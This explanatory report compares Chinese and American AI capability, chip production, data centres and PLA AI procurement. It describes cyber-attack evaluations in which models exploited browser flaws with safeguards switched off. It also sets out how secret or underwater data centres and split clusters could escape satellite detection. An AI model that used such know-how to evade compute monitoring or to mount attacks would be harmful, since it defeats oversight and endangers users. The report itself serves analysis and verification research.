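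The ExploitBench test used 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to TechInformed, it grades 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 24.4, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the final step, while the American models reached it in about 20 of the 41 tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not be able to get the same results from those models.

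In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt, which showed that it could find a path through the network. But the network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the attempt did not show that K3 could break into a real company.

GLM-5.2's score of 24.4 per cent seems low given CAISI's finding, the same month, that its cyber skills were only four months behind the American frontier. The most likely explanation is that the frontier had jumped in those four months. AISI had found that the gap between open and closed models in cyber tasks was narrowing, but warned that its data did not show whether open models would match the recent jumps made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, was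 six to seven months behind. Even so, it turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, and it chose what to measure. But anyone who doubts its results on an open model can rerun the tests. Companies' own scores deserve more suspicion, wherever the company is. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent ones for the same models. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between Chinese and American companies.

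### How a score becomes a number of months

Raschka's method is the simplest. He takes the day a company published a model's weights, finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well, and counts the days between. He takes the scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

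On 3 December the model had not changed, but Raschka put its lag at 93 days because another 29 days had passed. A lag measured in time rises every day and drops when a new model appears, so an estimate made just after a Chinese release will look better for China than one made just before it. On 3 December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and treats models within one point of each other as equal. It compares the best Chinese model with the best American one on each day and averages the results. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

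Chinese and American models rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts have to choose how to measure the lag between them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three options: comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above it, comparing it with the next one below, or fitting a smooth line through the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. That put it above GPT-5, which was eight months old and scored 150.0, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old and scored 153.5. By these comparisons, K2.6 was between five and eight months behind. Even that range is too precise, because Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3.

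Estimating the lag from a smooth trend line can give yet another answer. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open models were four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. But Epoch also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of eight points takes nearly seven months.

The size of the gap also depends on the index, and analysts could honestly have reported that K3 was either five weeks or three months behind. When K3 came out, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts said it could narrow the gap to "weeks". On Artificial Analysis's main index, K3 trailed only two American models, one of which, Claude Fable 5, had been out for about five weeks. On the firm's Progress Index, designed for comparisons over time, K3 was 95 days behind when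 its weights came out.

The table shows how estimates have varied, starting with *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) by Recorded Future, a company that analyses security threats.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | Chinese and US models | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI | data to December 2025 | best Chinese and best US models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
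| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | best open and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | open and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | about 3 months |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show a steady trend. Some compare countries, while others compare open models with closed ones. Epoch found that the two comparisons gave similar results up to 2025, when nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones closed.

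The gap between Chinese and American models can also look much smaller in scores than in time. Stanford University's AI Index said in April 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", and put the lead of the best American model in March at 2.7 per cent, according to Business Today (2026). In the same month Chan, a researcher who testified to Congress, described Chinese models as several months or more behind. Both could be true, since the top models score within a few per cent of each other and companies release new ones every few weeks.

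### Are the models tuned to the tests?

If a company trains a model on material that resembles a well-known benchmark or contains its answers, the model's score will overstate its ability. One way to check for this is to test models on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

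This result could mean that the makers of open models tuned them to public tests more than their closed rivals did, or that the private tests happen to cover skills in which open models are weak. It is a good reason to add a few months to a lag measured on public benchmarks, but weak evidence that anyone cheated.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also looked better on benchmarks than in use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of every other model, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 53. Agent Arena ranks models by how they perform when people use them for real work, including whether users praise, complain about or have to correct the results. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models there but only 13th overall after more than 17,500 sessions, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶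 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home. The two rankings measure different things, and 13th place is still strong, but a buyer who saw only the benchmark scores would expect better results than users got.

The launch also brought allegations that influencers had taken money to promote the model, which Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Such payments would not change the model's scores on independent tests.

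### What published weights can and cannot show

A tester who has a model's weights can run the same model as everyone else, as often as necessary, without the maker's permission. The maker cannot secretly swap in a better version for the test or take the model back after a bad result. The tester can also count the parameters and retrain the model to see what it does without its safeguards. American analysts had no SS-8 missile to measure, and they argued about its size for over three years, until the Soviet army drove one through Moscow.

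Few people can fully use this freedom. The weights of K3.1 Pro fill about 5.6 terabytes, and even a compressed version needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Many testers therefore pay to use a model on somebody else's machines and trust that they are getting the model they asked for.

Some Chinese models are closed. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but had not released the weights. Outsiders can test the model only through Alibaba's service, just as they test most leading American models through their makers' services. They can measure how well it answers, but they cannot tell how big it is or whether Alibaba has changed it since the last test.

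Weights also contain no record of failed attempts. The best-known report of a Chinese failure appeared in the *Financial Times* in August 2025. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and had gone back to Nvidia chips after repeated technical problems. Huawei had sent engineers to help, the newspaper reported, but no training run on its chips succeeded.

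This is moderately good evidence. The *Financial Times* is a careful newspaper and the account is detailed, but DeepSeek did not confirm it, and outsiders cannot tell how close the sources were to the work. The account fits the fifteen-month gap between R1 and V4, but other causes could explain the delay equally well, including a shortage of chips of any kind. A failed training run leaves nothing that an outsider can see, unlike the second N1, which left a wrecked launch pad that a satellite could photograph.

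Without such evidence, people draw broad conclusions from silence. For more than two months before K3.1 Pro came out, Chinese companies released only small, fast models while American companies released one flagship after another. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, recalled that many people began to ask whether Chinese AI was finished. The doubters had mistaken an ordinary pause between releases for a collapse. K3.1 Pro then cut the gap between the best open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's index from 12 points to three.

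### Did they copy?

Many Americans instead attributed the quiet months to American companies' recently strengthened defences against distillation, in which a company trains its model on answers from a rival's model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, involving millions of exchanges. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a joint report on Chinese models that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American ones.

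Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Anthropic sells the models it says its rivals copied, and it gains if governments or customers avoid those rivals. But it can see its own customers' traffic, so it has evidence that outsiders lack. Moonshot replied that K3 improved mainly because of original changes to the model's design. Moonshot has an obvious reason to say this, but outsiders can examine the design because the weights are public.

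She Zongming argues that K3.1 Pro answers the charge, since Moonshot improved its model after the Americans tightened their defences. This is some evidence against the idea that Chinese companies can only copy. But Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model would retain anything K3 had learned from American models, and Moonshot could have collected more of their answers before the defences improved.

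A model's weights cannot show whether it picked up another model's phrasing because its developer deliberately trained it on that model's output or because the output appeared on web pages in its training data. According to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, V3's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but the company had not copied them on purpose.

Copying would not make a model less capable, so it does not change the measured lag. It matters more for forecasts, because a company that depended on its rivals' answers would tend to stay behind them and would fall further back if they cut off its access. K3's results are consistent with this in one respect. It did far worse on cyber attacks than on general tests, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why.

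### Is China's best behind the curtain?

Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said at an event in May 2025 that the Chinese were doing better at AI than Americans thought. He added, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025).

The case against this is that Chinese companies gain by showing what they have. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) calls open release a very successful strategy and cites nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Kuiken's own commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made a related argument in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on how open AI strengthens China's industry. Chan adds that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, and companies cannot spread a model they keep secret. A small company like Moonshot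 also needs customers, and it put K3.1 Pro on sale 12 days before publishing the weights.

American companies have hidden models too, so the question is who hides them for longer. Suppose an American company finishes a model and releases it after a delay of *h*(US), and a Chinese company later finishes an equally good one and releases it after a delay of *h*(China). Then

true lag = public lag + *h*(US) − *h*(China)

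If Chinese models publicly lag American ones by three months, the two countries are actually level only if Chinese companies hold their models back three months longer than American companies do. The little evidence available suggests that American companies hold theirs back longer. One contributor to the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* noted that Anthropic already had Mythos in February 2026, well before outsiders could use it. The same person guessed that Moonshot had released K2.6 within about two weeks of finishing it, and put the true gap at around six months. That estimate is only a guess, but with an American delay of three months and a Chinese delay of two weeks, a public lag of three months would become a true lag of five and a half.

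Kuiken's assumption can also be checked against releases since May 2025. If Chinese companies had been hiding much better models when he spoke, they would have had strong reason to release them as American companies brought out new ones. OpenAI had released o3 a month before his remark, and in Epoch's index no Chinese model overtook it until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. A company is unlikely to have kept a better model hidden for eight months while losing customers to o3 and its successors.

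Kuiken had a stronger case when he said that Americans underrated China. When K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He was right about general benchmarks, but the cyber tests showed within weeks that Axios' headline that China had erased the American lead went too far.

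Chinese companies may become more secretive. Alibaba already keeps its largest models closed, and the House committee's report concludes that Chinese developers have begun to make money from their popularity. The government could also limit access. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes hypothetical scenarios in which Beijing screens powerful models before release, or at first shares them only with important institutions. Either policy would lengthen *h*(China), so the public lag would overstate how far behind China was.

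None of these comparisons would include a government laboratory that never released anything, and Kuiken's assumption is hardest to rule out for such a laboratory. But it would need as many chips as the companies have to match them, and Chinese AI companies are already short of chips.

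## Chinese AI chips and data centres: what can be counted from outside

A laboratory can keep a model secret, but training one takes thousands of specialised chips. Making or importing the chips, housing them and supplying them with electricity all leave evidence that outsiders use to estimate China's compute, the computing power it has for training and running AI models. The estimates consistently place China far behind the United States, but they vary much more on the number of chips. For 2025, published figures for Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, differ by a factor of four.

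### Chips, electricity and buildings

Analysts can estimate China's compute by counting the chips that Chinese companies make, the legal imports and the smuggled chips, then multiplying the number of each type by its speed. They usually give the total in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip with half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic counts as half an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but cautions that a chip's rated speed doesn't fully measure its performance.

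China's legal chip imports depend on politics in both the United States and China. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Legis1 reports that the first official confirmation that Nvidia had begun shipping its H200 there came at a congressional hearing in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that regulators require Chinese customers to use these chips only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Unrestricted sales would greatly increase the total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. A count of chips in China also misses those that Chinese companies use abroad, which can train Chinese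 models just as well.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved most of 39 planned data centres that were to contain over 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. That would be more compute than Huawei has at Horinger, one of the largest sites in China. But the plans did not specify where the chips would come from, so they are evidence only that someone hoped to obtain them.

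China's electricity supply sets an upper limit on its AI computing, but the limit is too high to be much use. Yew and Wen (2026) describe how fast the country is adding power in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ fifteenfold. They count more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. If Huawei's chips filled all of that capacity as they fill Horinger, China would have about 11 million H100-equivalents, over ten times what Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Most of the capacity must therefore be serving other purposes or standing empty.

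Satellite photographs show the buildings, but you can't tell much from a building's size and style about what is in it. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes Huawei's largest data centre, in Guizhou province, as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower. Cooling equipment is a better guide, because nearly all the power that chips use turns into heat, and the machinery that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. A rack of modern AI chips can use over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

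### Reading Horinger from its roofs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from cooling equipment to computing power. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a photograph, measure its fans and estimate how much heat it can remove. Then

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity that goes to the servers and network, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting.

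*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone had few or no cooling towers, so the paper excludes them. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts.

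Only part of that capacity was in use. Racks in the surrounding district were reportedly about 76 per cent full, which reduces the 286 megawatts to about 216. One of the four buildings was not yet operating, which leaves 170. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the evidence that the other three were running. Satellite images showed vapour over some cooling towers, cars outside one building, and coloured ghost images around some of the fans. These ghost images appear because satellites record different colours a moment apart, so a turning blade is in a slightly different place in each.

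Nobody outside saw the chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with whatever chip it was selling four months before the building opened. This gave 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is nominally equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs equal about 80,000 H100s, and the older chips raise the total to 81,000.

The largest American site by this measure is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 1,112,000. The comparison is therefore

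81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 7%

Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Horinger's computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or 3 to 13 per cent of Colossus 2's. The figure for Colossus 2 is firmer because it rests on a company disclosure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that SpaceX told investors it had installed at least 440,000 processors, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

The cooling model seems fairly accurate. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For a Google site in Nebraska, the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the model gives badly wrong results if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible amount for the building.

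Misidentifying the chips would matter even more. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has almost the same IT power as Horinger, 169 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates its compute at only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it probably uses the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The two sites could look equally powerful from above, yet Horinger would have two and a half times the compute.

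Horinger may not be China's largest site, either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another campus in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents, 11 per cent of Colossus 2. China would still be behind after all these corrections. According to Epoch AI, a Google site held the world record in August 2024 with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

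### Did Huawei make 200,000 chips or 800,000?

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes the testimony. The *Wall Street Journal* had estimated that Huawei would ship 800,000, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void*. Epoch AI later estimated 2025 production at 800,000.

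The two numbers probably measure different things. An AI chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory that feed them data. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found dies from the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. Kessler may have counted only the chips Huawei could make from Chinese parts. If so, the figure was defensible as an estimate of what Chinese industry could produce, but misleading as a guide to how many chips Huawei would have.

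Counting only dies gives a much larger number. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But each 910C needs two dies, and they can't be used without memory.

Epoch AI therefore based its 2026 estimate on memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated number, 2026 |
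|---|---|---|
| 950PR | ordinary, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese fast memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled fast memory | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

A third of these chips depend on foreign memory. Memory shipments are much easier to hide than data centres and would not appear in satellite photographs, so they are a weak point in the estimate.

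Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents. Feith (2026) cited a lower estimate in testimony to a Senate committee in June. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimated Huawei's output at 62,000 to 160,000 equivalents of Nvidia's newer B300, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic. Part of the gap may come from the choice of unit. A B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, so even 1.5 million 950s would equal only about 220,000 B300s.

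American officials have used high figures as well as low ones. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) questioned the assessments behind the White House's decision to allow H200 sales. The committee quoted press reports that officials had found a Huawei system performed as well as a similar one from Nvidia. But the Huawei system contains 384 chips and the Nvidia one 72, so equal performance would mean that each Nvidia chip did more than five times as much work as each Huawei chip. Low estimates help officials who want to show that export controls are working, while high ones help those who want to relax them. Kessler, however, also warned Congress that China was catching up quickly.

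Nobody outside Huawei has its production records, so analysts can check old estimates only against newer ones. By that standard, the most cautious forecasts for 2025 were too low. Kessler's ceiling was a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure, and the Council on Foreign Relations had treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. The *Wall Street Journal*'s estimate has been closest to the newer figures.

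The 2026 figure is harder to check. It matches a report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but Epoch AI took half of its total from another press report about Huawei's plans, so the two are not independent. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, or $8,000 per chip if it ships 1.5 million, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. The cheaper 950PR would lower the average, and Huawei uses some chips in its own data centres instead of selling them. But the low average could also mean that Huawei is making fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks.

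Even allowing for these doubts, Huawei produces far less compute than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much. If Huawei made twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates, it would still produce less than 8 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

### How large could a hidden site be?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) try to estimate the maximum size of a secret data centre from the number of AI chips that can't be accounted for. They start with Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which it could trace to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators could trace most of these with more effort, leaving about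 a million unaccounted for as the upper limit for a hidden cluster.

The last step, from 4.5 million to one million, is a judgement rather than a calculation. The unit also needs correcting, because Epoch AI's notes in *Largest AI Data Center* give the 20.2 million sold through 2025 in H100-equivalents, not actual chips. The limit is also very loose, since a secret site with a million H100-equivalents would be almost as large as Colossus 2. A government might also take over chips whose owners are known, and sales records wouldn't show this because they record who bought a chip, not where it is now.

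Electricity makes a site that large much harder to hide. A standard Nvidia server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so for 100,000 chips

100,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW ≈ 130 megawatts

The whole site would need 175 to 205 megawatts, including Epoch AI's usual allowances for networks, cooling and other losses. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

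Real sites differ widely, as Epoch AI's estimates show. They include the older Colossus site, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | MW per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 85 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 123 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 180 |
| Horinger | Huawei 910C, 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 210 |
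| Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 528 |

A secret site with Huawei's 910C would therefore need more than twice the power and cooling of an equally capable one with smuggled B300s, so smuggling the best chips makes a data centre easier to hide as well as faster.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot an undisguised site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts. Such a site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The coolers for 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a shipping container.

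Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to deliberately hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 threshold comes from a single study. Recognising a data centre in a photograph is also easier than searching a whole country for one. By December 2026 Epoch AI's catalogue of sites covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch AI has concentrated on large American sites. Because the catalogue is incomplete, a site's absence from it is weak evidence that the site does not exist. The incomplete search for missile sites in 1960 had the same limitation.

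In 100 days, even a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do nearly nine times the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3, if each chip worked as fast as DeepSeek's did during that training. But the site's owner would struggle to keep up with the largest American projects, because Colossus 2 has more than 100 times as much compute.

### Data centres under the sea

A search for cooling towers would miss an underwater data centre, because seawater cools it. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander has built commercial underwater data centres off Hainan and Shanghai. The Shanghai project has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts, enough for about 19,000 H100s if all the power went to their servers. Running 100,000 would therefore take more than five projects of that size.

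Their heat would be hard to notice. Carrying away 130 megawatts would warm about three tonnes of seawater a second by 10°C. A large coastal nuclear power station releases more than ten times as much heat, and currents would soon disperse the smaller plume.

An underwater data centre would leave other traces. Ships would have to lower the containers, which would need a heavy power cable, although a site beside an offshore wind farm could share the farm's cables. The chip purchases would be no easier to hide. Crews would also struggle to replace failed chips, a serious handicap in a large cluster, where some fail all the time. A government might hide 10,000 H100-equivalents this way, but hiding 100,000 would take a large marine construction project that nobody recognised as a data centre.

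### What the chips are doing

A count of chips gives their maximum computing power, but how much of it their owners can use depends on software. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C delivered 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. Based on the chips' specifications, the figure would be 76 per cent. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. The estimates of Chinese compute may therefore be too high, though better software could raise performance without any new chips.

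Better algorithms have the same effect. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, its data centre can do twice as much useful work without looking any different from above.

Outsiders also cannot tell how a company divides its chips between training new models and answering customers' questions. At DeepSeek's efficiency, the whole of Horinger could repeat V3's training in about a day and a half, and a satellite image taken a week later would show the same fans running. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If these were 910Cs, they would amount to less than half of Horinger. Chip counts are therefore consistent with the claim but cannot confirm it.

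Companies can also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 H100s, but each would draw only about 6.4 megawatts, less than any site that the recognition program found. Linking distant sites is slower and more complicated than building one large site, so a company with nothing to hide has less reason to do it. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, though tracking requires the cooperation of the countries that make and receive the chips.

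A failed training run gives off as much heat as a successful one, so outsiders cannot tell from Horinger's cooling towers whether the project is going well, just as they could not judge the Soviet project's progress from the construction work at Complex J.

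## The Chinese military's AI: announcements, tenders and self-criticism

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are the closest modern counterpart to the Soviet space programme. The state runs them, shows off their equipment and keeps its performance secret. But the PLA also advertises for suppliers online, and its officers and engineers publish articles about what could go wrong. Outsiders have learned from this material that the PLA is trying out AI in almost every kind of military activity, but not how much of the AI works.

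### Drones on parade

The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the military parade of September 2025, which featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly themselves alongside piloted jets. The parade could not show whether the aircraft can fly themselves, because that depends on their software. On the back of a lorry, a self-flying aircraft looks the same as one that needs a pilot on the ground, or as a mock-up. In the earlier Soviet dispute over the SS-8, analysts disagreed about the missile's size, which anyone could see, so the Moscow parade of November 1964 settled the matter.

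Official plans show what Chinese leaders want to pay for. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", the use of AI and related technology in war. The state broadcaster CCTV reported a general's view that this was a rare chance to overtake competitors. But Bresnick (2024) points out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has not published guidance on how it would fight with AI, and that its definitions are deliberately vague. Outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA is behind schedule, just as they could not tell whether a Soviet probe with no stated destination had failed to arrive.

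### Who sells AI to the PLA

PLA units post notices of many of their purchases online. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 bidders it identified, 1,560 won at least one contract and 338 won two or more.

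The organisations that won the most contracts were established defence suppliers. The state electronics group CETC won 90. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, so the Academy does real military work, whereas its Soviet counterpart mostly provided spokesmen for the space programme. Among the 338 repeat winners, state-owned companies received an average of about $747,000 per contract, over four times the average for other companies. But 243 of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Among these 243, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, with 20.

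McFaul and colleagues also found that each of the three groups won just over 60 per cent of the contracts it bid for. They suggest that state companies may face more competition than people thought, but the evidence is weak because they calculated the rates only for organisations that had already won at least twice, and each notice lists only the three best bids.

The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent. It may have bought more AI, or it may have advertised more of what it bought.

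The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to only $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. At $300 billion a year, these contracts would be less than 0.1 per cent of two years' spending. The PLA probably spends much more on AI through secret contracts and within larger weapons programmes, but the notices cannot show how much more. In a 2021 procurement study, CSET judged the PLA's investment in AI roughly equal to the US military's. The newer studies do not make that comparison.

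### What the units ask for

Award notices identify suppliers, but requests for proposals show more about what a unit wants. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large share of them closely. PLA units wanted software to recognise targets, track ships, find submarines in sonar data and work out satellites' orbits. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of faked video, sound and text, drawing on material in at least ten languages.

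Although the PLA is secretive, Probasco and colleagues think it publishes these requests to reach companies that have never worked for it and need to know what to build. The Soviet magazine *Radio* had a similar reason for printing Sputnik's frequencies. The requests are therefore probably more reliable than a speech or a parade. Many set deadlines of three to six months and offer little money, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting and expects some projects to fail.

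Some units also ask for commercial language models by name. Probasco and colleagues found requests for DeepSeek's models among those from 2023 and 2024, and the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of documents from a six-month period in 2025 that call for tools based on them. In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, gave examples of requests for models and American chips:

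| Date | What a PLA unit requested |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips |
| March 2025 | a system for cyber training that works with DeepSeek and can carry out "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips, for modelling work with DeepSeek and Qwen models |
| July 2025 | a server with Nvidia H20 chips, for simulations |
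| August 2025 | a DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths and images |

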